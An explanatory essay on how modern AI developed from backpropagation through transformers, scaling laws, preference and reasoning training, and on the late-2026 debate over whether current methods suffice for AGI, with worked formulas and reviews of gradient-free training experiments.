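In September 2017, after years of success with deep learning, Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and that his view was "throw it all away and start again". He did not believe the brain worked that way, and thought people clearly learn without huge numbers of labelled examples.

Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) raised a similar worry. Nearly every recent success in AI came from deep learning, which was essentially backpropagation, a technique more than 30 years old. The writer, James Somers, suggested that the field might therefore be at the end of a revolution and about to plateau. His evidence was reasonable for its time. A program that correctly described a pile of doughnuts also described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat.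 Changing one pixel could make a network misidentify an image. A network might need 40 million pictures to learn to recognise a hot dog, while a two-year-old needs one.

Hinton proposed moving forward with the "capsule", a group of units modelled on the columns of neurons in the cortex, which he hoped would recognise objects from any angle. He admitted to MIT Technology Review that capsules did not yet work, but called this "just a temporary annoyance", since backpropagation had disappointed people for nearly 30 years before it succeeded. Tenenbaum was encouraged by the same history in his own research on how people learn, but warned that it might take another couple of decades.

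The plateau did not come, and the systems of late 2026 still get their gradients from backpropagation. Capsules never caught on. Part of Hinton's complaint could be answered without giving up backpropagation, because a model that predicts the next word needs no human labels. Hinton proposed another alternative in 2022, but by 2023 he was suggesting that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than the brain's own method. The remark about the two-year-old has held up better, since language models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

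Somers was right that the field had one main trick, but the trick's age was a poor guide to how much more it could do. Backpropagation can compute the gradient for any network built from steps with usable slopes, so researchers can use it to train new designs. One of these, the transformer, appeared in June 2017, less than four months before his article.

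## Transformers, scale and the dispute over what is still missing, 2017 to 2026

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) to translate between languages. Most of the best translation systems at the time used LSTMs or similar networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step depended on the result of the one before it, so a GPU could not compute the steps in parallel, and any information the network needed about the first word had to be carried through every later step. A transformer processes all the words of a training text together, and each word can draw directly on any other word available to it.

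### Attention, step by step

"Bank" means one thing after "river" and another after "savings". A language model starts with the same list of numbers for "bank" in both cases, so it has to adjust the list to fit the words around it. It does this with attention. To update "bank" in "the river bank", an attention layer takes five steps:

1. It multiplies each word's list by three grids of weights, which gives three new lists per word: a query, a key and a value.
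2. It compares the query for "bank" with the key for every word so far, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose the query is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the keys are (0, 0, 1, 0) for "the", (2, 0, 0, 0) for "river" and (0, 2, 0, 0) for "bank" itself. The scores are 0, 4 and 2.
3. It divides the scores by the square root of the lists' length, so that longer lists don't produce extreme scores. Here √4 = 2, which leaves 0, 2 and 1.
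4. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. The results are shares that sum to 1: 9% for "the", 67% for "river" and 24% for "bank".
5. It adds up the values in those proportions. If one entry in the values happens to track whether a word concerns water, and is 0, 3 and 1 for the three words, the total is 2.24.

The layer then adds the result to the original list for "bank", which now carries some information about water. In matrix notation, with *d* for the length of the lists:

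Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

A transformer runs many such comparisons side by side, each with its own weights, then passes each word through a small ordinary network. It repeats both steps in dozens of layers. The final layer turns the last word's list of numbers into a probability for every token that could come next.

The network learns to match "bank" with "river" rather than being programmed to. Backpropagation sets the grids of weights, which it can do only because softmax is gradual. A layer that picked only the best-matching word would have no usable slope, like the on-off units of the 1960s. The addition at the end is a residual connection of the kind that made very deep networks trainable, and the loss is still cross-entropy. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. The Google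 group's contribution was to show that the recurrent part could be removed.

Comparing every word with every earlier word takes a lot of computation. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million. But transformers train very efficiently on GPUs and predict text better than LSTMs of the same size.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a transformer's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute increase, and that the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

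*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable. Their estimates were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The research group Epoch AI later reanalyzed the same experiments and got noticeably different constants, so the exact figures are less reliable than the shape of the curve.

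DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the data term, so Gopher was too big for its training set. Hoffmann's group therefore built Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). Chinchilla took about as much computation to train as Gopher and beat it on nearly every test.

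Training a transformer with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* operations. For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Training large models is practical because, as Wolfe described in 1982, computing a gradient takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the function itself.

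Models improve slowly with scale. Giving Chinchilla ten times the weights and ten times the data would take a hundred times the computation and cut the avoidable loss from 0.25 to 0.12. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) would rise from about 14% to about 16%. Differences that small can separate a model that writes plausible nonsense from one that follows an argument, but the formula doesn't predict which skills appear at which loss. Scaling laws partly answer Papert's complaint about the lack of a theory, though they don't explain the regularity they describe.

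### Training on human preferences

A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In 2022 OpenAI published a three-stage remedy in its work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote good answers, and the model trained on them in the usual way. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the rankings:

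P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r_A* − *r_B*)))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. This prediction again uses the sigmoid curve, and training is again maximum likelihood by backpropagation. In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

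With the penalty, the best possible new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β), where π₀(*y*) is the answer's original probability, *r*(*y*) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Like Bayes' rule, this formula multiplies a prior by a measure of how well each answer did. Suppose a blunt answer has a probability of 90% and a score of 0, and a helpful one has a probability of 10% and a score of 2. With β = 1, the helpful answer's probability rises to 45%.

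People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 already had most of the relevant abilities, and InstructGPT's extra training made the model use what it had learned, so the preference doesn't mean the smaller model knew more.

### Learning to reason from checkable problems

Human preference is a weak guide to whether a long proof is right, but a program can often check a final answer or run code. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained with such checks on a large scale. It wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning had strengthened the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

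A checker that returns "right" or "wrong" has no slope, so backpropagation can't pass through it. The way round this dates from the early 1990s. The model produces several attempts at a problem, and training changes each weight *w* according to

Δ*w* = ε × (*R* − *R̄*) × ∂log *p*/∂*w*

where *R* is the reward for an attempt, *R̄* the average over all the attempts, and *p* the probability that the model gave to the attempt it made. If two attempts out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 each, the average is 0.25. Training makes the right ones more likely, with a factor of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a factor of −0.25. Backpropagation computes the slope of log *p*, which is an ordinary quantity inside the network, and the checker supplies only the multiplier.

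If all eight attempts fail, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning on hard problems therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which training on text provides. The reward also applies to the whole attempt and doesn't show which of several thousand tokens contributed to the result. This is another credit assignment problem, at the level of tokens instead of weights. Backpropagation does not solve it, but averaging over a great many attempts does, using a lot of compute.

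In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration that a language model could learn to reason better without human examples of reasoning. To produce R1-Zero, it took a model already trained on text and trained it further using only automatic checks on its output. During this training, the model's score on a demanding American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of reasoning grew longer, though DeepSeek did not require this.

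### What the resulting systems can do

Progress has been fastest in mathematics, as one would expect in a field where results are easy to check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 with 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased model. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it is 17 million lines long, probably more than people have ever written in Lean. Other mathematicians confirmed the proof with several independent checkers.

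Publicly available models are not far behind. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of quick learning. Players have to work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the test compares the number of actions they take with the number people need. Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. Part of the improvement may come from the test setup, which was OpenAI's own with two settings changed. But a system that could only repeat familiar patterns would not get close to Astra's score.

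Results are more mixed on long or messy work. Astra scored 72.6%, with partial credit, on a test of operating ordinary computer programs, 57.9% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data-science tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its own researchers' work with AI agents as well as tests, reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully needed someone to step in at least once.

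Learning after deployment has improved mainly through better notes. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. When the window filled up during a long session, earlier models compressed the session into a summary and lost details each time. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier ones, but its weights don't change. Notes may be enough for facts, such as why a previous fix failed, but they are a poor substitute for practice at skills that are hard to put into words. Hassabis's complaint about a "goldfish brain" is still fair, though weaker than it was.

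Robots have gained from transformers too, since a network that predicts words can also learn to predict motor commands. By 2025 robots trained in this way could tidy kitchens they had never seen, slowly and with frequent mistakes. But no collection of recorded motor commands compares in size to the text on the web, and a robot can't attempt a task a million times in an afternoon without a good simulation. Robotics is therefore short of the two things that helped most in mathematics, examples to learn from and easy ways to check results.

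### What OpenAI has said about its distance from AGI

OpenAI's executives have made bolder claims about AGI than its official documents have. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman believed AGI had arrived but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked if OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company does not officially call the model AGI.

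About a week before the launch, other executives estimated how close OpenAI was to AGI. *OpenAI押注Astra* (董) summarises their interviews in *Time*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that it was not quite there, but expected an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Chen's figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how long the remaining 20% will take.

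OpenAI's most informative statement is the one on research, published on 6 September 2026, three days after the launch. In it, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The statement does not estimate how far away AGI is. By mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided what to scale up.

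OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra doesn't meet that definition because, by OpenAI's own evidence, it needs direction and has to be rescued in the middle of half-day tasks, so it isn't highly autonomous.

### The case that existing methods are enough

techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes a Forbes profile from early 2026 in which Altman said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", adding, "I don't think we need a big one." This implies that existing advances are nearly sufficient and that ordinary refinements will supply the rest.

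The best evidence for this view is that, over the past few years, larger or better-trained language models have acquired abilities that sceptics said they would never have, including multi-step reasoning and coping with unfamiliar puzzles. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that new paradigms have tended to arrive when the old one could no longer turn more computing into better results. Language models still improve with more computing, so he thinks the leading companies have no reason to take a risk on anything else. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already have.

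If existing models can do research, they might also lead to AGI indirectly, by finding whatever is missing themselves. The present advances would then be sufficient in practice, even if their design is not, because people would not have to discover anything more. OpenAI is betting on roughly this with its target for March 2028.

The weakest point is that halving the avoidable loss takes about a hundred times as much computation. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, nearly fourfold a year, each halving would take about three and a half years. But most of that growth comes from spending, which would have to increase a hundredfold every five years to keep up that rate. If spending levelled off and only the hardware improved, each halving would take eleven years. The supply of human text is also limited. Reinforcement learning gets round this, but mainly for problems that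 a program can check, and it can take years to tell whether a new business will succeed or a research question is fruitful.

### The case for one or two more discoveries

Hassabis has long held a middle position. In late 2025 he argued that companies should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer would be needed. He has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as the gaps. On consistency, he finds it odd that a system can win medals in mathematics and still make mistakes on school problems, which a person with the same medals would hardly ever do. By October 2026 he nevertheless put AGI within three years.

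Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and argued that research was coming back, now with big computers. He said the fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

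Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is evidence against a strong form of this claim, since the games were new to it. The score doesn't refute Sutskever, because he wants an explanation of why people need so little training material, and Astra had trained on far more than any human player before its first game.

### The case that language models are the wrong line

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to work on an alternative to language models. One of his two main arguments is that text leaves out most of the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which the eyes have sent the brain about two megabytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach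 human-level intelligence by training on text alone. He proposes training networks to predict an abstract summary of what happens next in a video, rather than every pixel, and to plan using those predictions.

His second argument is that if each token has a chance *e* of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens avoids such an error with a probability of (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 1% and 1,000 tokens, that is about 1 in 23,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the errors being irrecoverable. If each line of the Riemann proof had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected mistake, the whole proof would have had about one chance in 24 million of being right. Reasoning models notice many of their own mistakes and go back, and Lean rejects the ones they miss. His argument about text has held up better, and the slower progress in robotics is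 consistent with it.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, objects to how people measure progress. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a high score in a familiar subject may reflect only practice. He favours systems in which a neural network guides a search through possible programs, so that the system finds a new program for each new task. His organisation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test for efficient learning, and Astra effectively matched people on it. The result is strong evidence against the idea that systems developed from language models could never cope with novelty, though Chollet's definition would also count Astra's enormous training as experience.

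Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training, and that a dependable intelligence must also manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The mathematics of 2026 partly supports him, because the Riemann proof relied on Lean, the kind of symbolic system he has in mind. But he expected that people would have to build neural networks and symbolic systems into one design. Instead, a trained network learned to write Lean much as it learned to write French. Pearl made a related objection, that prediction from data can't by itself reveal causes. Agents partly meet this objection by running experiments.

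### What researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. The report included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

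People often cite the figure as a verdict on language models, but the survey question was narrower. A respondent who thought AGI needed one modest addition to the transformer would have given the same answer as one who thought the transformer was a dead end. The word "current" in the question also dates quickly. Training on checkable problems had been public for only months when the report appeared, and Alexander counts it as a landmark alongside the transformer. If it was a new approach, the majority may have been right that scaling existing methods would fall short, and the field found an addition almost at once. If it was an extension of existing methods, the majority looks too pessimistic, at least about how far those methods would go. Models have since proved two of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and gone from very low scores to nearly full marks on a test designed to expose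 their weaknesses. Neither achievement amounts to AGI on most definitions, so the survey's prediction remains open, but its respondents were judging a different set of systems from those of late 2026.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Alexander argues that AGI is not necessarily distant even if the sceptics are right that it needs another paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will typically last about *T* more. The transformer arrived nine years ago, so by this rule the median wait for an equally revolutionary successor is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

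These figures follow from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between one paradigm and the next. Suppose *T* years have passed and *t* remain. The share of the interval already over is *T*/(*T* + *t*), and it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is shorter than *t* exactly when that share exceeds *T*/(*T* + *t*), which gives

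P(next advance within *t* years) = 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*t* + *T*)

With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, the chance is 3/12, or 25%. The answer depends a great deal on which past advance the missing one resembles:

| An advance as big as | Years since (*T*) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
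| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Backpropagation's revival (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 40 years | 360 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning. The last column shows the method's drawback. The formula has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite, so it supports "possibly soon" and "possibly not this century" equally well. That is enough for Alexander, who only wants to rule out confidence that AGI is far away.

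The assumption about timing leaves out everything else known about the field. The easy discoveries may have been made first, which would lengthen the wait. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as they mature, and that the two effects roughly cancel. He says AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate and will soon have AI helping as well, so he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. His list of landmarks gives this some support, since the last three gaps are seven, five and two years. But the gap before those was 43 years, and a list drawn up from memory tends to overrepresent recent events.

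A more serious problem is that the formula gives the chance of any comparable advance, when AGI would need the right one. If there is an even chance that the next paradigm supplies what is missing, the 25% falls to 12.5%. The chance falls further if two advances are needed, as Hassabis allows. The same formula follows from assuming that advances arrive at a steady but unknown rate, which makes the chance of two within *t* years the square of the chance of one. The chance of two advances as big as the transformer is then about 6% within three years, and reaches 25% only after nine.

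A discovery also takes time to be fully used, as in the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander answers that most of those years went into scaling up, and that the data centres now exist, so a company could give a promising new method enormous resources almost immediately. This is persuasive if the new method runs well on existing chips, as the transformer did.

### Byrnes's case for a different kind of learning

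Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to make future AI safe, agrees with Alexander that a missing paradigm is no reason to relax, but disagrees with him on almost everything else. Alexander expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and progress at the same rate. In 2025, Byrnes expected one that would look irrelevant until shortly before it overtook everything else.

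He takes the human cortex to be a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts almost from scratch. Its design has to fit in the genome, along with everything else, and it changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and ourselves. Yet humans used it to invent farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without researchers having to adapt the brain to it. He concludes that a simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has yet worked out what it is.

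In his view, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them to a useful level but offers no obvious way past it. He points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them and created a new sign language with its own grammar. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not invent one.

He thinks that training the new kind of system to human level could take a single gaming GPU, or about a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He also thinks that getting from "clearly relevant to AGI" to far beyond human ability might take no more than 30 person-years of research over two years. Most of the difficulty would come earlier, in getting the method to do anything that language models can't. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples,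 where most of the work was in reaching the level of a skilled player.

The analogy is less favourable than it looks, because a Go program can play millions of perfect simulated games and no simulation of business or biology allows that. Early versions of a new method would also probably be weak and inefficient, and engineers could combine them with language models, so the gains might come gradually. Evolution only keeps changes that help at the time, which suggests that the brain's algorithm developed from many parts that were each useful on their own. But, as with a steam engine, engineers copying that algorithm piece by piece might still get nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

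The claim about imitation has held up worst. It described pre-training well, but reasoning models also learn from whether their own attempts succeed, and Byrnes had predicted that this would not carry them to general intelligence. He expected language models to remain productivity aids, comparable to a good code editor. He also argued that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a very long time, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved despite its fame and a million-dollar prize. A mathematician working with a language model has now proved it, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a code editor. The proof is 17 million lines long, though, and if a short, elegant one exists, nobody has found it.

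Byrnes's test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Hardly any people could pass it, so it is too strict as a definition of AGI, but it does describe the kind of long, uncheckable project on which agents still need human intervention. His claim that a far more efficient algorithm remains to be discovered is much harder to test. By his reasoning, the research leading to it would look like toy models until very late, so a lack of visible progress is consistent with his being right or wrong.

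## Thought experiments and substitutes as tests of necessity

AI has only one history, so nobody can observe how it would have developed without backpropagation, probabilistic methods or deep learning. The available tests are all indirect: one can imagine AI without one of these advances, try to replace the advance with something else, look at how brains solve the same problems, prove that some ability is indispensable, or count the discoveries so far and guess how many remain.

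### Christiano's graduate students

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a thought experiment to judge how much the ideas of recent decades had mattered. He imagined giving smart graduate students from 1990 a big budget and all the non-AI technology of 2017, especially its hardware, data and software tools. He thought it plausible that 20 good students could nearly match the AI of 2017 in three years, both at learning from labelled examples and at reinforcement learning. He expected them to find the most important tricks, but to miss many other clever ones and remain a few years behind the best systems.

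If Christiano is right, the refinements made to deep learning after 1990 only hastened its success, like the draught in Mackie's house fire. Part of his evidence was that, while writing about AI safety, he had independently come up with the algorithms behind two celebrated results, the Go program AlphaGo Zero and a method of generating realistic images. He took this as a sign that such ideas are natural and not very hard to find.

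If the students could also ask one yes-or-no question a month, such as whether to explore a certain approach, he was more confident and put their chance of success above 50%. Christiano didn't think this advice could replace a real theoretical insight. But the answers to 36 well-chosen questions can distinguish between nearly 69 billion possibilities, and some single answers would have saved years. For example, Hinton's group still expected layer-by-layer pre-training to help in 2012, two years after Schmidhuber's group had done very well without it.

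The 1990 students in the thought experiment would already have had backpropagation, Pearl's book on Bayesian networks and the basic idea of a convolutional network, so their success would not show whether AI needed any of these. Christiano was less willing to bet on students from the 1970s, who would have had none of them. The target was also the AI of 2017, when the transformer was only months old, so reaching it would still have left the students far from today's language models.

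### Rerunning LeCun's 1989 network

Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, ran a similar experiment in practice in 2022. He rebuilt LeNet, the 1989 network that read handwritten zip codes, and then improved it with later ideas. He wrote in *Deep Neural Nets* (ICLR Blog Track) that the original paper "reads remarkably modern" apart from its tiny network and dataset.

The 1989 network had 9,760 weights and trained on 7,291 images of digits. Training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy repeated it on his laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. The original images no longer exist, so he used shrunken digits from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, and the original misread 102.

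He then changed the loss, used a newer version of gradient descent, shifted the training images by a pixel at random, and added dropout and ReLUs. Together these changes cut the errors by about 60%. He also tried a training set about seven times as large:

| Training images | Errors with 1989 methods | Errors with later methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 54 | 24 |

On this small problem, three decades of ideas helped more than using seven times as much data did. None of the ideas was necessary for the network to work, though, which fits Christiano's view. The comparison also overstates what the students could achieve, because Karpathy knew in advance which ideas had succeeded. Even so, he ran out of ideas that helped. A small transformer did worse than the convolutional network, and he concluded that further large gains would take a bigger network. Someone sent back to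 1989 would have lacked the computing power for that.

One of Karpathy's changes bears on probabilistic reasoning. He replaced the squared-error loss used by LeCun's group with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Errors on the training images fell from 45 to zero, but errors on the test images rose slightly, from 82 to 87. So an explicitly probabilistic loss did not by itself help the network recognise new digits. This is weak evidence about language, because a sentence can continue in many ways, while an image of a digit usually has one right answer.

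Karpathy kept backpropagation, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer training would take without it. Finding one gradient by nudging each of the 9,760 weights takes 9,761 forward passes. If the forward pass is a third of the work of an ordinary training step, the 1989 workstation would have needed about 27 years to train the network this way. Karpathy's laptop would need a little over three days, about as long as the workstation took with backpropagation. For a network this small, 33 years of hardware progress can therefore make up for the lack of backpropagation. For a network a million times as large, nudging takes a trillion times as much work, and no foreseeable hardware could make up for that.

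### Whether 1960s computers were fast enough

The same figures can be used to estimate how long training would have taken on earlier machines. LeNet needs about 64,000 multiplications to process an image, and about three times that to train on it. Training involved roughly 168,000 image presentations, or about 32 billion multiplications. An IBM 704 from the 1950s could do fewer than 5,000 multiplications a second, so the multiplications alone would have taken more than two months, and the program's other operations would have added to that. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, could do a million or more operations a second and might have finished within a day or so.

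Computers could thus have completed one training run by the mid-1960s if anyone had known what to run. Making the network useful would have been much harder. The IBM 704 would have needed more than twelve seconds to read each digit, and the CDC 6600, which was fast enough, cost millions of dollars, enough for a post office to hire many clerks instead. Neural networks were also a poor fit for early computers because a network has to fetch every weight from memory for every answer, while a conventional program reuses a few instructions. And researchers seldom get a design right the first time. LeCun's group could repeat a three-day experiment on a workstation, but few people in 1964 could have booked the world's fastest computer for dozens of attempts.

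An earlier discovery of backpropagation would therefore probably have led to some impressive demonstrations in the 1960s, and perhaps a better reputation for neural networks, but not to the deep learning progress of the 2010s. Thought experiments that add or remove one advance generally have this problem, because the effect depends on what else was available. Backpropagation was far more useful once computers were cheap.

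### Estimating the gradient from random changes

Without backpropagation, researchers would not have had to nudge one weight at a time. A program can nudge all the weights at once in a random direction *u*, measure how much the loss changes, and treat the result as a rough estimate of the gradient:

*ĝ* = [*L*(*w* + *su*) − *L*(*w* − *su*)] / 2*s* × *u*

Here *w* stands for all the weights and *s* for the size of the nudge. The estimate takes two forward passes, however many weights there are. Evolution strategies are methods of this kind. At each step they test many copies of the network, each with its weights nudged in a random direction, and move the weights towards those of the copies that did best.

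The two-weight network from the explanation of backpropagation had a gradient of 12 for *w₁* and 2 for *w₂*. If the random direction raises *w₁* and lowers *w₂* equally, the loss rises at a rate of 12 − 2 = 10, so the estimate is (10, −10), which has the wrong sign for *w₂*. A direction that raises both weights equally gives a rate of 14 and an estimate of (14, 14). Neither estimate is accurate, but their average is (12, 2), the exact gradient.

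A network with more weights needs more random directions for the errors to cancel. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, show that with *d* weights and *n* directions, the average squared error in the gradient estimate is (*d* − 1)/*n* times the squared length of the gradient. To keep the estimate equally accurate, the number of directions has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. Each direction also takes more work in a larger network, so the work per step grows with the square of the number of weights, whereas with backpropagation it grows in proportion to the number of weights.

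Experiments confirm that this is a severe handicap when a language model learns from scratch. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, trained a model with 355 million weights using one random direction per step. Its loss stalled near 8.5, while the same model trained with backpropagation got below 3.0 in the same number of steps. A loss of 8.5 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a loss of 3.0. More steps would not have helped much, because the model had practically stopped improving after the first few thousand.

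Chaubard and colleagues got better results by splitting a small LSTM-based model into parts that learn separately from different kinds of text. Each part has fewer weights, so its gradient is easier to estimate. With about 8.4 million weights in total and 150 hours of GPU time, a two-part model reached a loss of 1.76 per byte of text, compared with 2.00 or more for an undivided model. But the parts can't share what they learn, and sharing is one of deep learning's main strengths.

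Another approach is to use an enormous number of directions. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made testing mutated networks about a hundred times faster. They used this method to train a small language model made entirely of whole numbers, which ordinary backpropagation can't train directly because whole numbers have no usable slopes. With more than a million mutated networks per step, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a transformer of similar dimensions trained with backpropagation. But it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was a weak baseline because it was trained with a basic form of gradient descent that hardly anyone now uses for language models.

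### Why fine-tuning is easier

Evolution strategies do much better at fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 mutants per step. The task was to solve Countdown arithmetic puzzles, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). A model with 7 billion weights improved from 31% to 67%, while the best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 55%.

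Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce this advantage. In their tests on two smaller models and four tasks, reinforcement learning scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points. They also found that a model fine-tuned on Countdown with evolution strategies got steadily worse at an unrelated test of common sense, even after it had stopped improving at Countdown. Its weights had moved about a thousand times as far as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Updates in random directions change nearly every weight, whether or not it is relevant to the task. They tested forgetting on only one unrelated task and used small populations, so better versions of the method may cause less forgetting.

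Larger models can also learn this way. Sarkar and colleagues raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a 2025 mathematics contest from 7% to 33%. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026), a 13-billion-weight model learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones slightly more accurately than it did with backpropagation. The method appeals mainly because it needs less memory. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-weight model takes about 600 gigabytes with backpropagation and about 60 with forward passes alone.

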